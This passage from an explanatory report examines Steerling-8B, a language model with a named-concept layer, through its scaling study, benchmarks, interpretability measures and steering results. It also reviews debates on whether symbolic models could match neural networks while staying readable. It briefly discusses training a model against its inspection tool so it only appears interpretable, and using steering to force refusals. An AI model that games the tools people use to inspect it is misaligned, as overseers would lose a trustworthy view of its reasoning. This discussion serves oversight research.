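At first, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered towards them. They therefore used mid-training to teach the model to respond to added directions. This helped, but steering only matched the overall score that prompting had reached on the earlier version. Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting but produced worse text.

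Steering may be more useful for suppressing behaviour. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that editing concepts reduced the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer from 80% to 29%. Training a LLaMA model on 10,000 corrective examples had a smaller effect. One of the paper's two methods copies the concept activations of the sentence "I cannot help with that" into the response. This method can turn any answer into a refusal, so someone still has to decide which prompts need it.

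### What the scaling study found

To measure what the concept layer costs, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models: next-word transformers and diffusion models, each with and without the layer. For each family they set four computing budgets and trained four to six sizes of model at each one, with more text for the smaller models. They estimated the lowest loss possible at each budget and fitted

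lowest loss = a × Cᵇ,

where C is the amount of computation. A separate fit estimated the floor, which is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

| Family | Exponent b | Fall in loss with ten times the compute | Floor (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word | −0.060 | 13% | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-word with concepts | −0.070 | 15% | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 11% | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
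| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 15% | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The researchers conclude that the penalty for interpretability is "a small, fixed offset". In their June 2026 summary, the offset is a small constant gap between the loss curves with and without concepts, which have the same slope. In the full paper, it is a small change in the exponents. These claims differ because curves with different exponents do not stay the same distance apart.

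In the fits, models with the concept layer improve faster, so the gap would shrink. Madsen and colleagues warn that this is probably misleading. The library is the same size in every model, so the concept layer takes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. This makes the smallest models perform unusually badly, so the later improvement looks steeper.

Neither version suggests a penalty that grows with size, but the evidence covers a limited range of compute. The paper says the study spans three orders of magnitude, but the budgets it lists run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. Each power law was fitted to only four points. The estimated floors are too uncertain to support firm conclusions, and taken literally they would mean that the concept layer makes very large models better at predicting text.

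Steerling-8B was a test of the fits, since it used about 250 times as much compute as the largest budget in them. The fit with a floor predicted a loss of 2.61 nats (units based on natural logarithms), and the actual loss was 2.72. The model therefore gave the correct tokens about 10% less probability on average than predicted. A fit without a floor missed by 0.47 nats.

This is a fairly good forecast of how a model with the layer would perform. It does not measure how much the layer reduces performance at that size, because the study has no 8-billion-parameter model without the layer.

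### How capable the model is

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size. The first average below covers seven benchmarks of common sense, knowledge and mathematics. The second covers six benchmarks for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Training compute | Base model | Instruction-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6% | 33.6% |
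| LLaMA 2 7B | about 2 | 48.2% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3% | 37.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3% | 51.7% |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4% | – |
| LLaMA 3 8B | about 16 | 60.0% | 55.4% |

Steerling-8B scores about 11% below the six base models' average of 57.8%, close to the "within 10%" that its developers report. The instruction-trained version scores about 26% below its peers. LLaDA, another diffusion model, used about twice as much compute as Steerling-8B and scores 10 points higher in the base comparison and 21 points higher in the instruction-trained one.

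Both the concept layer and the pretraining could have contributed to the gap. The developers found that they had masked too much of the text late in pretraining and had included too little mathematics and code. Mid-training on 150 billion better-chosen tokens raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 14% to 44%.

The peers came out between 2023 and early 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 solve nearly all problems like those in GSM8K and handle far harder work. Steerling-8B is roughly as capable as a small open model from 2023, but it is still far more capable than any other model in this report whose developers built in named concepts from the start.

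### What the four interpretability measures show

The developers also report that models with the layer become easier to understand as they grow. They base this on four measures, all of which improved with compute in the smaller models.

| Measure | Steerling-8B after mid-training | Did training target it? |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss: error in detecting labelled concepts | 0.002 | Yes |
| Independence loss: overlap of known and unknown parts | 1.55 | Yes |
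| Concept contribution: share of the score outside the remainder | 0.876 | Indirectly, through the reconstruction loss |
| Concept alignment: match between a concept's name and its top words, from 1 to 5 | 3.77 | Not in pretraining, but the steering practice did |

The first two measures are training losses, so their improvement shows that larger models meet their training targets better. This is weaker evidence than an independent test of understanding.

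A concept loss of 0.002 is also close to what a model could get while ignoring the text. The labelling network assigned about eight of the 33,732 concepts to a typical chunk, so a model that always gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would have a loss of about 0.0022. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) provides better evidence, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts, although the labels in that test have the weaknesses described above. Ismail and colleagues had earlier found that AUC stayed flat as models grew.

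Independence worsened sharply in the last third of pretraining, recovered in mid-training, and reached its worst reported value, 2.86, after instruction training.

The concept contribution of 0.876 combines known and unknown concepts. It is calculated as

(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |remainder|).

In the "deposit" example, this measure is (5 + 2)/(5 + 2 + 1) = 0.875. It would be the same if the named concepts contributed nothing and the unnamed ones contributed 7. Madsen and colleagues do not divide the 0.876 between the two, so it does not show how much of a prediction passes through names that people can read. Because the measure uses absolute values, it can also be high when the two contributions cancel. If the named concepts contributed 4, the unnamed ones −4 and the remainder 1, it would be 0.89, although the concepts together added nothing to the score.

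People can name unknown concepts after training, and Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents a sample of 50. But these names are guesses about what the trained network has learned, as are the labels on the nodes of neural-backed trees.

Concept alignment is the most informative of the four, because the scaling runs did not train for it. A language model judged whether the words that each concept's direction favours most fitted the concept's name. The average score of 3.77 means most of the words usually fit, with some noise.

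A human study tested the concept names. For 100 concepts, nine participants saw only the words unusually common in text labelled with the concept. They found a recognisable idea in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27% and an incoherent list in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, eight people rated possible names without knowing where they came from. Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other participants 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72 or less.

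These results suggest that the Atlas names are about as good as names people would choose. But the participants never used Steerling-8B, so the results don't show whether its concepts help people predict its output or notice its mistakes.

### Do the concepts drive the output?

*Steerling-8B*, a short forum post with the same title as the release announcement, objects that training on concept labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The post calls this "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model against the tool people use to inspect it.

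Madsen and colleagues have a good reply to the strongest form of this objection. The concept directions take part in the calculation, and adding one changes the text. Madsen and colleagues also argue that fixing the library in advance makes explanations more stable. Sparse autoencoders can find different features each time someone trains them.

But the exact sum is weak evidence that the layer picked the right concepts. The remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, so the three parts always add up to the original hidden state. If the layer had missed tenancy law, the remainder's contribution to "deposit" would have been 5.5 instead of 1.0, and the total would still have been 8.0.

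Training ties the concepts to the prediction by sometimes dropping the remainder and, at first, using the true labels. Guide Labs reports that removing the remainder from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is evidence that the concepts carry most of the useful information, but the unknown concepts were still in place during that test.

Leakage is also possible. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. Raising or lowering it would change each word's score by exactly the calculated amount, but a reader could not tell from its name everything it does. None of the four measures tests for leakage directly.

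Another objection is that the transformer below the layer holds nearly all the parameters and remains dense and uninterpreted. The layer can show that tenancy law favoured "deposit", but not how the transformer computed that tenancy law was relevant. Topics also explain some choices better than others. For example, "French geography" might favour both "Paris" and "Lyon" as the capital of France without explaining why the model produced one rather than the other.

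The developers accept this limit. They say they do not claim the whole model is understandable, and that their guarantee covers only specific questions about inputs, concepts and training data. Their claim about training data is weaker in the full paper than in the company's posts. In the paper, they claim only that the system finds passages similar to an output, not that those passages caused it, whereas *Alignment Without Retraining* refers to documents "that shaped" the output.

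### Tests by outsiders

Nearly all the evidence comes from the developers, who have a commercial interest in the result. In June 2026 Guide Labs introduced Clarity, a platform built on Steerling-8B, as a research preview for invited users.

The company has released the model's weights, so others can check its work. In Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?*, an engineer ran the model on a desktop machine and described how the concepts add up to a score. The article demonstrates the model but doesn't test whether the named concepts are the right ones.

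*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) is a more demanding test. It replaced Steerling-8B's concept activations with chosen values and tried other internal methods on an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Overall, it concludes that such methods cannot correct language models' errors, even when the internal representations are nearly perfect.

This result is limited evidence for two reasons. The paper describes all 33,732 concepts as medical, but medicine accounts for only about 8% of the library. It also appeared in March 2026, before Guide Labs had described a version of the model trained to follow instructions. Still, the paper tests whether responses are correct, while the developers' own steering scores measure only whether a concept appears in the text and whether the text reads well.

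## Would a tree or program as capable as a large network be easier to understand?

Steerling-8B is a language model in which some of the inputs to the last step are named, but the transformer before that step remains uninterpreted. A more ambitious plan would replace the whole network with a fully readable model, such as a tree or an ordinary program. Nobody has built one that predicts text as well as a large network, so researchers have mostly argued about whether it would be easier to understand. They have often done so in posts and comments on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites about AI safety.

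Sceptics make three claims that the debate often runs together:

- A tree or program that predicts as well as a large network must contain as much information.
- A model that contains as much information is as hard to understand.
- Learning cannot find readable systems of this ability.

If both claims about information hold, a tree as good as GPT-4 would be as hard to read as GPT-4. If only the claim about learning holds, a more readable model might exist, but nobody would know how to get it.

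### Does equal capability require equal information?

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (1a3orn, 2023) argues that large networks are hard to read mainly because of what they learn about, rather than because they are made of matrices. Text covers everything that exists, as well as things that might exist or never could, so a model that predicts all of it well must represent all of it in some form. To complete a million sentences like "The Eiffel Tower is in", it must store a million answers or rules that produce them. 1a3orn predicts with high confidence that any model as capable as transformers will at first be very hard to interpret.

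Shane Legg proved in 2006 that a predictor able to learn all sequences up to some level of complexity must be about that complex itself. Suppose a program 1,000 bits long guesses the next bit of any sequence. A second program can run the first and output the opposite of each guess, which takes only a little more code, say 50 bits. The predictor then gets every bit of that sequence wrong, so a 1,000-bit predictor cannot learn every sequence that a 1,050-bit program can produce. *Glass box learners want to be black box* (Cole Wyeth, 2025) uses Legg's result in a related argument.

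The theorem applies equally to trees, networks and programs. But it covers predictors that must work on every sequence, including ones designed to make them fail, and human text is not designed that way. It also gives only a minimum size, and a trained network may be far larger than that, which would leave room for a smaller program. How much a smaller program would help depends on the scale. A program with five parts is clearly easier to read than a network with 5,000, but nobody could read a program with a trillion parts or a network with a quadrillion.

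Widening OpenAI's sparse networks made them more capable with the same number of non-zero weights. This is compatible with 1a3orn's claim linking capability to information, because the positions of the weights also store information, and a wider network can hold more of it. Choosing 10,000 positions out of a million can encode about 81,000 bits, and choosing them out of four million about 101,000. Steerling-8B does not test the claim, because its concept layer sits on top of a full-sized transformer.

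### Does equal information mean equal difficulty?

The same content can be easy or impossible to read depending on its form. A compressed file of a novel contains the same information as the printed text, but nobody can read it. Similarly, the parity rule takes one short sentence in English but over a million leaves in a tree that tests 20 bits one at a time. Wyeth points out that a maximally compressed object looks like noise, and suggests that a system will come to look that way too as it understands more.

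*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) discusses how two networks can do equally well on their training data and still compute their answers in essentially different ways. One could be much easier to read than the other. They could also behave differently on new inputs, so a readable replacement that matches a network in tests might not match it elsewhere.

OpenAI's sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of dense models of the same ability. This is evidence against the strict claim that equally capable models must be equally hard to understand. But the models were small and the tasks were simple, so we can't infer much about whether a model as good as GPT-4 could ever be readable.

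### How much of the readability is in the labels?

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that symbolic models look readable mainly because their parts are labelled with words. One of his examples is a diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these makes the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. If we replace the words with random strings, the model gives the same answers, but a reader can no longer tell what it is about. Wentworth concludes that checking whether a node labelled "tree" in a symbolic model really tracks trees is as hard as checking whether a neuron does.

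This argument barely applies to the bank's tree, whose top test is about debt because the number comes from a column in which the bank records debt. It is much stronger for quantities that a model computes. For example, the "vehicle" node in the neural-backed tree also responded to seashores. *The Story So Far* reports a similar problem with features inside language models. A feature that researchers took to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God at all.

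Labels are also only part of what makes a tree readable. Suppose someone renames debt payments x17 and years in the job x3. A reader can still see that everyone with x17 over 0.4 and x3 over 5 gets the same prediction, find the smallest change that would reverse it, and list the inputs that an edit would affect. Barceló and colleagues' results about which questions are easy to answer do not depend on the features' names. Some of Wentworth's readers similarly distinguished a model's structure from the names in it.

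Wentworth later extended his argument to large handwritten programs. Their variables often stop matching what their names suggest, which causes many ordinary bugs. He added that the problem is much worse in a machine-generated system of the same size. One reader replied that this gives up the original claim, since nobody had said that symbolic systems were perfectly readable.

### Understanding a system part by part

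Some symbolic systems are too large for anyone to hold in mind, yet people understand them well enough to repair and improve them. Defenders of symbolic models cite as examples the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan, which computes how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. A programmer can fix the code that detects collisions in a game without knowing how the engine plays sound, as long as the collision code and the sound code exchange only a few well-defined values.

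This works because the structure limits which parts can affect one another. If 1,000 parts can all interact, there are 499,500 pairs to consider. If each part interacts with only five others, there are 2,500. The parts can contain the same amount of information in either case.

Seet and colleagues want to build such limits into machine learning models, an approach they call localised architecture. They imagine a decision tree that can choose its tests from a large library of functions. Training would penalise each non-linear interaction in proportion to the number of features it combines. If the penalty were 1 percentage point of error per feature, a test on the product of debt and age would have to lower the error by more than 2 points to be worth including. The penalty is meant to prevent the tree from hiding unlimited complexity inside a test, as neural trees can.

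The drawback is the number of combinations that training has to search. With 100 features, there are 4,950 possible pairs and about 75 million groups of five, and the library may contain many functions for each. Seet and colleagues concede that training would be extremely inefficient, and they doubt that such a tree could compete with neural networks for most practical purposes on current hardware.

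In the longer term, Seet and colleagues propose different hardware. Graphics chips exchange data so quickly that densely connected models are practical to train. Hardware with slower connections would push designers towards models whose parts interact less, with more capable nodes to compensate. Seet and colleagues compare six technologies, from ordinary digital electronics to molecular machines. They expect molecular machines to be efficient and easy to simulate, but there is no practical way to manufacture them yet. The paper contains no experiments of its own, but it cites Brain-Inspired Modular Training, which penalises an ordinary network's connections during training and has made small networks more modular with only a slight loss of performance.

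A person can also trace any single decision through a tree. In the discussion of Wentworth's argument, a critic granted this but doubted that it would help anyone predict what a huge tree will do in a new situation, especially if the tree takes its own output as input. A researcher who works on program synthesis (the automatic writing of programs) replied that traceable decisions are already an advantage over neural networks, and that the same criticism applies to any large software system.

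A decision tree can be easy to read and still hard to predict when it runs many times. One such tree has a single test, whether n is even. If it is, the tree outputs n/2, and otherwise it outputs 3n + 1. The output then becomes the next n. Anyone can check each step, but starting from 27, the tree takes 111 steps to reach 1 and climbs as high as 9,232 on the way. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1, and mathematicians tried for decades after 1937 without proving it. A language model also runs many times when it writes a long answer, so a readable rule would not guarantee that its behaviour is predictable.

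### What it costs to understand a network

A large model may have too many parts for people to understand it as a whole, even if they can understand each part. This was the main dispute in the discussion under Daniel Filan's *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* (2020). Filan wants developers to understand a network's internal workings well enough to judge, before they release it, whether it could cause a catastrophe. He hopes training can encourage transparency with little or no loss of performance, and cites research on training networks so that small decision trees can represent them.

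A critic in the comments replied that this seemed to work only for simple tasks. When recognising certain speech sounds, the network had an AUC of about 0.95 and the tree about 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Filan had also cited the argument that many models perform about equally well, so some should be readable. The critic compared this argument to expecting short players in the NBA because the league has many players.

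The critic also thought that the work of understanding a network grows at least in proportion to its size, and probably faster. At the time, training an image classifier cost about $50. Researchers had spent perhaps ten person-years understanding one, which at $250,000 a year comes to $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the cost of training. The critic acknowledged that this was a rough estimate and that counting the cost of collecting data might reduce the ratio by a factor of ten.

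Filan answered that training costs also grow faster than the network. By combining published trends for language models, he estimated that they rise with the number of weights to the power of 1.6, though he said it was not obvious that the trends could be combined in this way. Suppose understanding a network costs 50,000 times as much as training it, and the network then becomes 1,000 times as large. On his estimate, that ratio falls to about 800 if the work of understanding grows in proportion to the network's size, but rises to about 800,000 if it grows with the square of the size.

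Even a ratio of 800 would be prohibitive for a large model, but these figures are based on people doing the work. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim have since used language models to write explanations of individual weights, which removes most of the labor cost. This would not fully satisfy Filan, who wants the explanations to come from a trusted algorithm and would accept a learning system only if someone had already made it transparent and verified it.

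A symbolic system avoids much of this effort only if people understand it while they build it. Filan and his critics discussed laptops as an example. Manufacturers understand laptops because engineers developed them in stages over many years, but nineteenth-century scientists who were handed one would find it very hard to work out. A huge tree or program from an automatic search would be more like the scientists' laptop.

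### Can learning find readable systems?

People could also write the whole program by hand. The expert systems of the 1980s and the long-running Cyc project tried to encode knowledge as explicit rules, but statistical methods overtook them in language and vision. An August 2025 LessWrong discussion about whether inscrutability had always been inevitable raised a dilemma for this approach. If programmers write facts such as "tires are usually black" into the code, they must include countless others, and the code becomes hopelessly complicated. Otherwise, they must write code that learns such facts. That code can be short and clear, but the code that trained GPT-3 was too, and it produced a network that is hard to understand.

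Wyeth reaches a similar conclusion, though he calls his argument intuitive speculation. He thinks a fairly short program for intelligence is possible, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. He relies partly on Blum's speedup theorem, by which some problems have no fastest program. One of his readers explained that each faster program in the theorem's proof replaces a long calculation with stored answers. So for these problems, programs get faster by storing more rather than by becoming more elegant. But the problems are artificial, and the same may not be true of ordinary tasks.

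CART shows that a transparent learner can produce readable contents. It chooses its tests without human help, and people can still read the resulting tree. The more hopeful participants in the 2025 discussion wanted something similar on a vast scale, with learned beliefs, goals and decision rules stored separately in known formats. Nobody could read all of a billion learned facts, but a person could look one up or inspect the goals alone.

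Some evidence suggests that learning can find readable programs. *One Life to Learn* (2025) describes a system that explores an unfamiliar environment and writes a model of it in code. Simulations inside that model correctly identified the better strategies for reaching goals. The program synthesis researcher in the 2022 discussion also mentioned an automatically written program that matched the best character-by-character language models of its day. Modeling the whole world this way would probably be harder. A reader of *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*, a 2025 research agenda, objected that the agenda seemed to need a revolution in automatic program writing, or even a complete solution to it.

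Wentworth doubts that adding readable structure to a network in advance will work. In *Why Not Just Train for Interpretability*, an imaginary dialogue, a character proposes using a decision tree, or a mixture of trees if one is not general enough. The reply is that people already tried this with random forests, which were messy and performed poorly by today's standards. Wentworth argues that the world divides naturally into certain concepts, which researchers have to discover. He compares guessing them to drawing a map of New York without looking at the city, and says that a wrong guess produces a mess that gives few clues about what to change.

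A member of the team behind OpenAI's sparse networks replied that crude guesses had already helped, which suggests that researchers can make progress without first getting nearly everything right. Sparse autoencoders assume only that few features are active at once, yet their features seem closer to natural concepts than single neurons do. Limiting the connections between features made the circuits simpler still.

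Another reply came from a researcher who had spent months making a DNA language model easier to read. Many of its neurons matched recognisable concepts. But for CRP, a pattern 22 base pairs long, the model had a group of neurons that each responded to one position, instead of the single neuron the researcher had hoped for. This supports both sides, since the training made the model more readable but the researcher could not have guessed its concepts beforehand.

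Steerling-8B tests choosing concepts in advance at a larger scale. In the scaling study, the concept layer did not appear to reduce performance more as the models grew, so a fixed list of named concepts is compatible with learning at this scale. However, the model also relies on unnamed concepts and an unexplained remainder, so the list is far from complete.

For sparse networks, the main obstacle is the extra computing power they need. In the comments on Wentworth's dialogue, the OpenAI researcher called the estimate of 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power quite pessimistic, because the team had made little effort to improve efficiency, but thought the method was unlikely ever to match the best ordinary training. Another commenter said that a light preference for readable structure hardly changes the network, while a strong one makes it much less capable, unless the structure matches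 real divisions in the world. In that case, the same constraint could make the network both more readable and more capable.
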